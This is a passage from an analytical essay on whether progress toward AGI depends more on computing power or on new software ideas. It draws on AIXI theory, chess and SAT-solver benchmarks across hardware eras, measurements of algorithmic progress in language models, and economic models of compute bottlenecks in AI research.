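Self-AIXI saves only the computation needed for planning. Its predictions still come from an average over all computable environments, so it remains incomputable. Most of the computation shifts to the predictor, as a critic on LessWrong had said it would.

Prediction is also a less reliable guide when the data record someone else's actions. In a game that Kim and Lee constructed, pressing button 1 on every move earns a reward of 1, starting with button 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns, say, 0.2. Suppose the recorded player completes the sequence only one time in ten after starting with button 1. AIQI, their agent that predicts rewards without modelling the environment, learns from these records that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it chooses another button. AIXI models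 the game itself and would press button 1 every time.

Language models learn from records of human behaviour, so they face a related problem. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after seeing signs of an infection, so in medical records a prescription is evidence that the patient has one. A model trained on such records may treat its own prescription as evidence of an infection. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions and argue that an agent avoids them by observing the results of its own actions. In one set of tests, language models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but often played badly, and giving them more examples of expert play often did not help. According to the review, models were still unreliable at interactive tasks in early 2026. They have improved quickly, however. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted conversion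 of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

### What the comparison with AIXI explains

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe training on internet-scale data as a way to approximate universal compression, with the approximation improving with scale. Adding planning to the resulting predictor gives something close to AIXI's design, so they see some theoretical support for the view that current methods can go quite far. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

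They are also cautious about brute force, which needs steeply increasing amounts of compute to keep improving approximations of AIXI. Simply giving a brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, and they credit most progress to more efficient search. They also do not think AIXI's theory was the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, from which an engineer could not learn how to build a modern combustion engine.

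A sceptic can also object that calling every learner an approximation of AIXI explains nothing. A program that always predicts a 50% chance of heads is also an approximation of Solomonoff induction, though a very bad one. Without a limit on the error, the description fits any result. The central theorem has a similar weakness, since it states that a network with the lowest possible loss reproduces the distribution of its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues remark that, under their unrealistic assumptions, convergence follows "tautologically".

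The objection is overstated for simple sources, where the theory predicts exact probabilities that a network could fail to match, and trained networks did match them. It is much more convincing for language models, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the internet. One indirect test is that, when the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift on average as it extends a sequence with its own predictions. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this condition. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible loss, which real models do not reach. This defence is fair, but it means that the failed test does not count against the theory, and the theory does not predict how large the remaining gap should be.

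Language models therefore give the hardware argument only partial support. Their success depended on far more compute than earlier researchers had, but also on transformers, introduced in 2017, and an enormous supply of human writing. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human text suits human tasks well, while a universal machine may give such tasks very little probability. Training on this text provides the better prior that program search lacked. A faster computer running AIXItl in 2012 would still have lacked both the transformer design and this prior.

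### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Some cognitive scientists doubt that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published a formal proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They concluded that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

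Their proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. A developer can draw examples from a distribution D of situations and human-like responses. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of responses that count as human-like, out of a set B of all possible responses. The task is to find an algorithm A, with a description of at most K bits, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the size of the situations. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so A has only to beat chance by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With 1,000-bit situations, a margin of 1/n², and one acceptable response out of two, an algorithm that is right 50.0001% of the time would pass. The learning method also needs to find such an algorithm only with some probability, which may shrink in the same way.

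The Ingenia Theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. The theorem places no restriction on the learning method, so it would apply to neural networks and to anything that replaces them. But it assumes the widely believed conjecture that no fast method, even one using random choices, can solve every problem whose answers are easy to check.

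The proof converts a problem already known to be hard into a learning problem. In the hard problem, strings of bits each carry a label, 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The proof treats the strings as situations and the correct labels as human-like responses. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would then solve the hard problem, because one could run it and test its output on fresh examples. If the output beat guessing, a good short program would have to exist. If repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. But if the conjecture holds, the hard problem has no fast solution, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists either.

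Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires the learning method to succeed for every distribution that can be sampled, including artificial ones built to be hard, but human behaviour is only one narrow kind of distribution. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to exclude other data, then show that learning is still hard for what remains. It would also have to account for the biases of real learning methods, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

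This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI, because the proof uses no facts about human behavior. If "legal chess moves" replaced "human-like responses", the same proof would show that learning legal chess moves is intractable. Yet programs learn them easily from examples, because the rules of chess are far simpler than the worst case.

### How far worst-case limits apply

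Encryption illustrates the worst case. A short program can expand a secret 256-bit key into an endless stream of bits that looks random. If the program and key together take 1,000 bits, Solomonoff induction is expected to make fewer than 1,400 errors and then predict the rest of the stream. If the cipher is secure, no learner with a feasible amount of compute will do noticeably better than guessing. A practical network therefore cannot match Solomonoff induction on every source, and its success depends on whether the source has patterns that training can find.

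Human language and behaviour clearly have many such patterns, or language models could not predict text as well as they do. How much of human cognition can be learned this way depends on people and their environment, so a theorem about all distributions cannot settle the question. Guerzhoy's reply does not settle it either, because a flaw in an impossibility proof is not evidence that the task is easy.

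The theorem also concerns how the required time grows, so it gives no figure for situations of a fixed size. In the threshold model, it therefore cannot show that R, the compute AGI requires, exceeds the compute developers will have. Genewein and colleagues include complexity theory among the limits that even a superintelligence would face, but add that approximate solutions often work well with far less compute than the worst case requires. For example, no known method quickly finds a travelling salesman's shortest route on every possible map, yet delivery companies plan good routes for hundreds of stops every day.

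## Experiments with old software on faster hardware

Proofs about ideal agents and worst cases do not establish how much the programs people use gain from faster hardware. Researchers can test this by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. If faster hardware could substitute for new ideas in software, the old program would perform as well as the new one when given a fast enough computer.

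### Chess engines from different decades

Chess suits such tests because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and the Elo scale gives all players comparable ratings. A player rated 100 Elo above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the available points, and a player rated 400 Elo above can expect about 91%.

The LessWrong user hippke began by estimating how well new chess software would have played on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could examine, matching each limit to the computers of an earlier year. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke first estimated that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. The follow-up, *A closer look at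 chess scalings (into the past)*, revised the date to 1997. Home computers running the chess programs of their time reached that level only in about 2006, so better software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

The follow-up also measured how much strength Stockfish loses with less compute. Stockfish lost only 97 Elo points when its search shrank by a factor of 16, from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, but it lost 536 points when its search shrank by a factor of four, from 17,000 positions to 4,300.

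Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for the opposite test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). A new chess program may play better on any computer or only be better adapted to large ones, and a match on modern machines cannot show which. In reply, hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared two old programs with Stockfish 13.

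| | Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013 to 2021 | 1994 to 2020 |
| Growth in compute | 8-fold | About 200-fold |
| Total gain in Elo | 379 | 1,215 |
| Old program's gain from new hardware | 189 | 274 |
| Share of progress credited to hardware | 50% | 23% |
| Positions the old program needs for each one the new program needs, at equal strength | About 30 | 800 |

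Rebel was one of the strongest chess programs of its time. On modern hardware it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. The share of the improvement credited to hardware is smaller over the longer period because each doubling of speed adds less than the one before. hippke concluded that no fixed percentage describes hardware's contribution well.

Rebel also seems to have fallen further behind newer programs as computers got faster. On a 1994 processor, it examined about 90,000 positions per move and had a rating of 2415. Stockfish 8 reaches a similar rating with about 17,000, so Rebel needs roughly 5 times as many. When Rebel examines 16 million positions per move, Stockfish 13 equals it with only 20,000, so Rebel needs 800 times as many. The first ratio is rough because it compares ratings from different lists and uses an older Stockfish, but these differences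 probably can't explain an increase from 5 to 800.

The tests count only the compute a program uses during play. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network, which its developers trained on modern computers. Some of the progress credited to software therefore came from earlier computation that would have been infeasible in 1994. For this reason, Christiano had wanted to exclude knowledge gained from such computation.

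An earlier test attributed much more of the improvement in computer chess to hardware, about two-thirds, and the other third to software. Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, ran the test in 2010, and VandeWettering (2014) described it in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*

### Why the shares disagree

A similar experiment with logic problems helps to explain such disagreements. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true. Engineers use these programs to check circuit designs, for example. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three modern ones on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

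| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best modern solver solved 106 problems on the old computer, while the best old solver solved 93 on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

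In 1999 the best available combination solved 73 problems. New hardware alone adds 20 and new software alone adds 33, but the two together add 122. If the hardware is upgraded first, it accounts for 20 of the 122, or 16%. If the software is upgraded first, the hardware then adds 89, or 73%. Most of the gain requires both, and neither order is more correct, so a single percentage for hardware means little.

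The comparison somewhat favours the modern solvers. Researchers had assembled the problems from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had used the same collection to tune their programs. The new computer also had about 85 times as much memory as the old one, so speed was not its only advantage.

### Surveys of many algorithms

Few fields have kept old programs in working order, so most broader studies estimate the effect of hardware from historical records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for about half of that improvement. Go programs and various physics simulations showed a similar split.

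These estimates are noisy. In 2008, for example, the Swedish chess rating list switched to faster computers at about the time a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so the jump in its ratings had two causes. Grace also warned that people had chosen some of the examples, including the physics simulations, because they had improved quickly. Robin Hanson, in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, suggested that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates because faster computers let researchers try more ideas.

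Sherry and Thompson studied a wider sample of 113 types of problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021). Algorithms for about half had improved little or not at all, while those for 14% had seen transformative improvement. At moderate problem sizes, algorithms for between 30% and 43% had improved at least as much as hardware. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), Liu and colleagues later found that about half of the problems they studied already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as possible. For those problems, further progress must come from hardware, smaller savings or approximate answers.

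A better algorithm often has a larger advantage on larger problems. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and a good one takes about n·log2 n. With 1,000 items the good method is about 100 times faster, and with a million items about 50,000 times faster. Faster computers let people take on larger problems, so hardware progress makes the same algorithmic discovery more valuable.

Thompson and colleagues attributed more of the progress to hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, and steady gains required exponential growth in it. But software improved during the same years, and some of the newer software would have been useless on slower machines. The share attributed to computing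 power can therefore include gains that also needed new ideas, as in the SAT experiment.

### LSTMs and transformers

For language models, the question is whether an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a model could reach the same prediction accuracy with 1/22,000 of the compute. Forecasters often multiply such a gain by the growth in physical compute and call the result "effective compute". This treats a tenfold gain in software as equivalent to a tenfold gain in hardware.

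Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the factor of 22,000 came from. They began with ablations, replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements the team did not test, the total was below 100.

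The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. For each design, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates prediction error to compute:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. A and α are constants for each design, and a larger α means the error falls faster as compute grows. The transformer had an α of 0.093 and the LSTM 0.067. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much compute to get the improvement that a transformer gets from ten times as much (10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24).

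In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gap to a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A transformer with older versions of four components had almost the same α as the modern one, so most later design changes seem to save a fixed proportion of compute.

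Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 study had recommended spending most of any increase on the model, but the 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this change made training 3.7 times as efficient at the 2023 level of compute.

With the smaller improvements, the total at that level is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. With only 10^16 FLOP of training compute, the total could be as low as 20, less than the factor of 32 assigned to Moore's law over ten years.

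The result weakens the case for keeping old software and waiting for faster computers. Extra compute still improves an LSTM, but the LSTM falls further behind the transformer as compute grows, much as Rebel fell behind Stockfish. The result also weakens the claim that only software mattered, because the transformer would have saved far less compute on the computers of 2012. In the threshold model, where R is the compute that AGI requires, a new idea may lower R by a large factor only if R is already large.

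The numbers are much less certain than the direction. The 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding fixed the result measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledged that more tuning might make LSTMs scale better, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have put little effort into scaling LSTMs. They did not test improvements in training data.

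Earlier results are mixed on whether a model's design changes its scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, in models of speech sounds, but they cite several other studies that found little change in exponents between designs.

### Disputes about scale dependence

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, acknowledges that efficiency gains might depend on scale but has too little data to test this. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues differ from Gundlach and colleagues by attributing the efficiency gains largely to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations count against this view, at least for the changes to network design that they tested.

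The research organisation Forethought argued in 2026 that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues had found. Their calculation treats mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with scale, which contradicts the assumption that it is fixed.

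Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a major source of recent progress, works poorly in small models. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes. But Forethought found no conclusive evidence on how the benefit of this training changes with compute, so the results for prediction error may not apply to all of a modern system's abilities.

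*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best with a lot of compute because they expected to have more of it each year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they compare only the algorithms that people found.

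*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. It also reports that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, which shows that software still matters a great deal among companies with similar hardware. If algorithms work better at scale, some of the gains credited to compute may come from compute and algorithms together.

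### Why some programs can use more compute

Some programs run faster on a faster computer but don't give better answers. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, finds key words in the user's sentence and builds a reply from stored rules. On a computer a million times faster, it would give the same reply sooner. A larger memory could hold more rules, but somebody would have to write them.

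A chess program that searches a tree of moves can use faster hardware to look further ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a naive search needs about 35 times as much compute for each additional move by either side. Good programs stop examining a move once they find a reply that refutes it. At best this reduces the factor to about the square root of 35, or roughly six, which matches an estimate that Grace quotes. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore lets a naive search look about two moves further ahead, and a good search about four.

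Ken Thompson, who worked on the chess program Belle, found that searching one move deeper added about 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000, and less for stronger ones. At that rate, the thousandfold increase adds about 400 points to the naive program and 800 to the better one. Even in chess, where a program can simulate the rules perfectly, adding compute to a naive search is a poor substitute for a better search.

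A program that searches does not necessarily benefit much from faster hardware. Grasp and siege both search for solutions to logic problems, but twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. A program can also be limited by something other than speed, as MC-AIXI was in Pac-Man when it could remember fewer than four moves.

The LSTM has a similar weakness, because it must keep everything it needs from a text in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back directly at earlier symbols. This probably helps explain why transformers gain more from additional compute. Transformers can also process all the symbols of a training text at once, which suits modern chips that do many calculations in parallel. The FLOP comparison leaves out this advantage, so the LSTM's disadvantage on modern hardware is even larger in practice.

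### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use growing computing power, especially search and learning, repeatedly overtook programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Building in that knowledge helped at first, he wrote, but eventually held back progress. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

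In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke reads Sutton's essay as claiming that more computation yields gains of orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms yield a factor of two or less. The experiments contradict that claim, since the right algorithm reduced the computation needed by a factor of 800 in chess and perhaps thousands in language models. But Sutton's main argument is about which methods to develop, and the experiments give it some support. MapleSat was the weakest of the modern SAT solvers on the 1999 computer, and siege was the weakest of the old ones. Each was the best of its group on the 2019 computer, so someone choosing solvers by their results on the slower machine would have rejected the ones that did best on the faster one.

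Forethought cites a similar result for training data. Removing text that people judge to be low-quality improves a language model when compute is limited, but one study found that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing.

Critics reply that the general methods also contain much human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) with the example of image-recognition networks. People designed these networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this from data. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* similarly argued that most progress in computer chess before neural networks came from many small, chess-specific tricks as well as more compute.

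Brooks's objection is a strong one against leaving everything to computation, but it does not refute the narrower advice to prefer methods that improve with scale. That advice supports the hardware argument only to a limited extent, because researchers have to find those methods first. They published the LSTM in 1997 and the transformer only in 2017.

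## How computing power helps researchers find better software

Researchers usually find out whether a method works by running it, so they may not find a good method until they have computers powerful enough to test it. More compute may therefore bring AGI nearer even if McCarthy was right that only ideas are missing. In the threshold model, this means that S, the quality of the best known software, depends partly on C, the compute available.

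### More experiments and larger ones

Researchers can rarely predict from theory which change to a neural network will improve it, so they train the network with and without each change and compare the results. Most changes fail. If one idea in 100 works, a laboratory that can run 100 tests has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does, and a laboratory that can run 1,000 will probably find about ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists these extra experiments among the benefits of compute. But the benefit shrinks as testing continues. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random ideas is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

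A small test can also mislead researchers about which method is better. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the standard one in small runs of 10^17 FLOP, the same amount at 10^18, and half as much at 10^19. A laboratory with only enough compute for the smallest run will reject it. One that can test several sizes may notice the trend before the new method overtakes the standard one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale in a similar way. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute budgets, about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, may explain more of the measured progress in algorithms than new inventions do.

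Hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates. Hanson's explanation is that new algorithms need fast machines, either for testing or because they work only at scale. If progress in algorithms came purely from theoretical insights, the two rates would have no reason to match. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, accepts Hanson's explanation only tentatively. Growth in research funding could also have raised both rates.

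### AlexNet and the hardware lottery

The best-known case is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that dates from the 1980s. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games. They wrote that the network's size was limited by the chips' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected faster chips and more data alone to improve the results.

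Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks were held back for decades because they need a great many multiplications at once, and ordinary processors did little work in parallel. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

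This history supports the claim that hardware can delay the discovery of software, since the central idea behind AlexNet had existed for more than twenty years. But better hardware was not the only change, because AlexNet also used newer training techniques and 1.2 million labelled photographs. Once AlexNet had worked, researchers quickly found ways to do the same with less compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount needed to match its accuracy has since fallen about threefold a year.

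Hooker argues that graphics processors are best suited to ideas that reduce to large matrix multiplications, and describes how capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks, ran poorly on them. If AGI needs an idea that fits today's chips badly, a laboratory could buy many more of those chips and still have trouble testing it.

### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in training methods. Barnett chose innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he added up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

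| Innovation | Purpose | Operations used (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a transformer's central calculation | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

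The transformer experiments took little computing power by present standards. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could perform all their operations in about 11 hours at full speed. In 1997, when the LSTM appeared, the fastest supercomputer would have needed almost a year. Testing ZeRO, by contrast, did not require training a whole model, but it did require hundreds of chips at once.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that restricting compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But for innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by a factor of only about 1.3. If the trends continue until 2028, the median innovation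 of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so researchers must have used more compute than the figures show. However, they might have managed with less if compute had been scarce.

Company accounts suggest exploration is very expensive. Epoch AI used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this with the spending of two Chinese companies that had published their figures before selling shares.

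| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs, which produce the models that the company releases, accounted for 10% to 23% of the spending. The other 77% to 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the share for experiments alone was smaller. Experiments also leave chips idle more often, so their share of the operations performed is probably lower than their share of the spending.

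Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what the leaders have learned. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Companies that spend heavily on compute for exploration could have hired more researchers with the money, so they evidently thought the compute was worth buying, though this doesn't prove that discoveries require so much of it.

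### AlphaEvolve

Researchers can also use computing power to generate the ideas. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. A language model reads some of the earlier versions with their scores and suggests changes to the code. The system runs the test, keeps the most promising programs and repeats the cycle. The model's training steers it toward programs that are likely to be useful, guidance that exhaustive search lacked.

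*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that thousands of suggestions were enough, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, had needed millions. The researchers were willing to use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. At that rate, testing 1,000 candidates would take one machine about 11 years, but 1,000 machines could do it in about four days.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when a 1969 method is applied twice. It also found a rule for scheduling jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Another of its discoveries sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which reduced training time by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

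AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is modest, since researchers achieve that much about every three days if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. It still matters for the hardware argument because AlphaEvolve turns additional compute into better software with little human effort. But AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the answers, a limit it shares with universal search.

### Researchers and compute in one formula

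If compute and researchers both produce better software, the value of extra compute depends on how easily each can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu describe research output with a standard economic formula:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the compute used for research, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company substitutes between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

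The next table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Output starts at 1, and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below one, the two are complements. Even unlimited labour cannot raise output past a ceiling, because researchers lack the compute to run more experiments. When the elasticity is above one, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The table gives both inputs equal weight, so it also describes a laboratory that adds compute without hiring anyone. More compute raises output at every elasticity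 in the table, which supports the claim that compute contributes to research, but below one it soon stops helping unless research labour grows too.

The elasticity also affects a possibility that economists and AI researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

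θ · A^φ · F^λ

where θ is a constant and φ shows whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If σ is above one, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1. At exactly one, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and equal weights, the first sum is 1.2 and the second 0.85, so the same research process explodes in one case and not in the other.

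Below 1, an explosion requires φ itself to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by measuring how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They collected wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

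In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A second model replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Its estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

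A simplified example shows how the same accounts can support both answers. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a company that used to spend equally on staff and compute now spends four times as much on compute as on staff. The tenfold fall in price has led it to use 40 times as much compute per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 1.6.

Now suppose frontier models have meanwhile grown, so a useful experiment needs 100 times as many operations. Each experiment costs ten times as much as before, and the company runs 60% fewer of them per researcher. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen by a much smaller factor than the price has risen, which implies an elasticity of 0.4.

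The data cannot show which model is right. The first model is in doubt because, if raw compute were the correct input, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, yet the estimate changes completely. The second model has a different weakness. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI, working from similar reports, put OpenAI's research compute at two thirds of its training compute and noted that nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two.

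Whitfill and Wu describe their other tests as qualitatively similar. But in one of them, they calculated compute prices differently, and the first estimate fell from above the crucial value of one to 0.89.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson had examined the general objection a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, with equal weights on the two inputs, software progress could never exceed about six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers were added.

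Davidson doubts that the manufacturing studies are a good guide to an intelligence explosion. They compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by perhaps a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many factors of ten. They also measure only the effect of more workers, not of smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that every researcher in the field became as good as the best employee. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster. A laboratory with abundant labour could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones.

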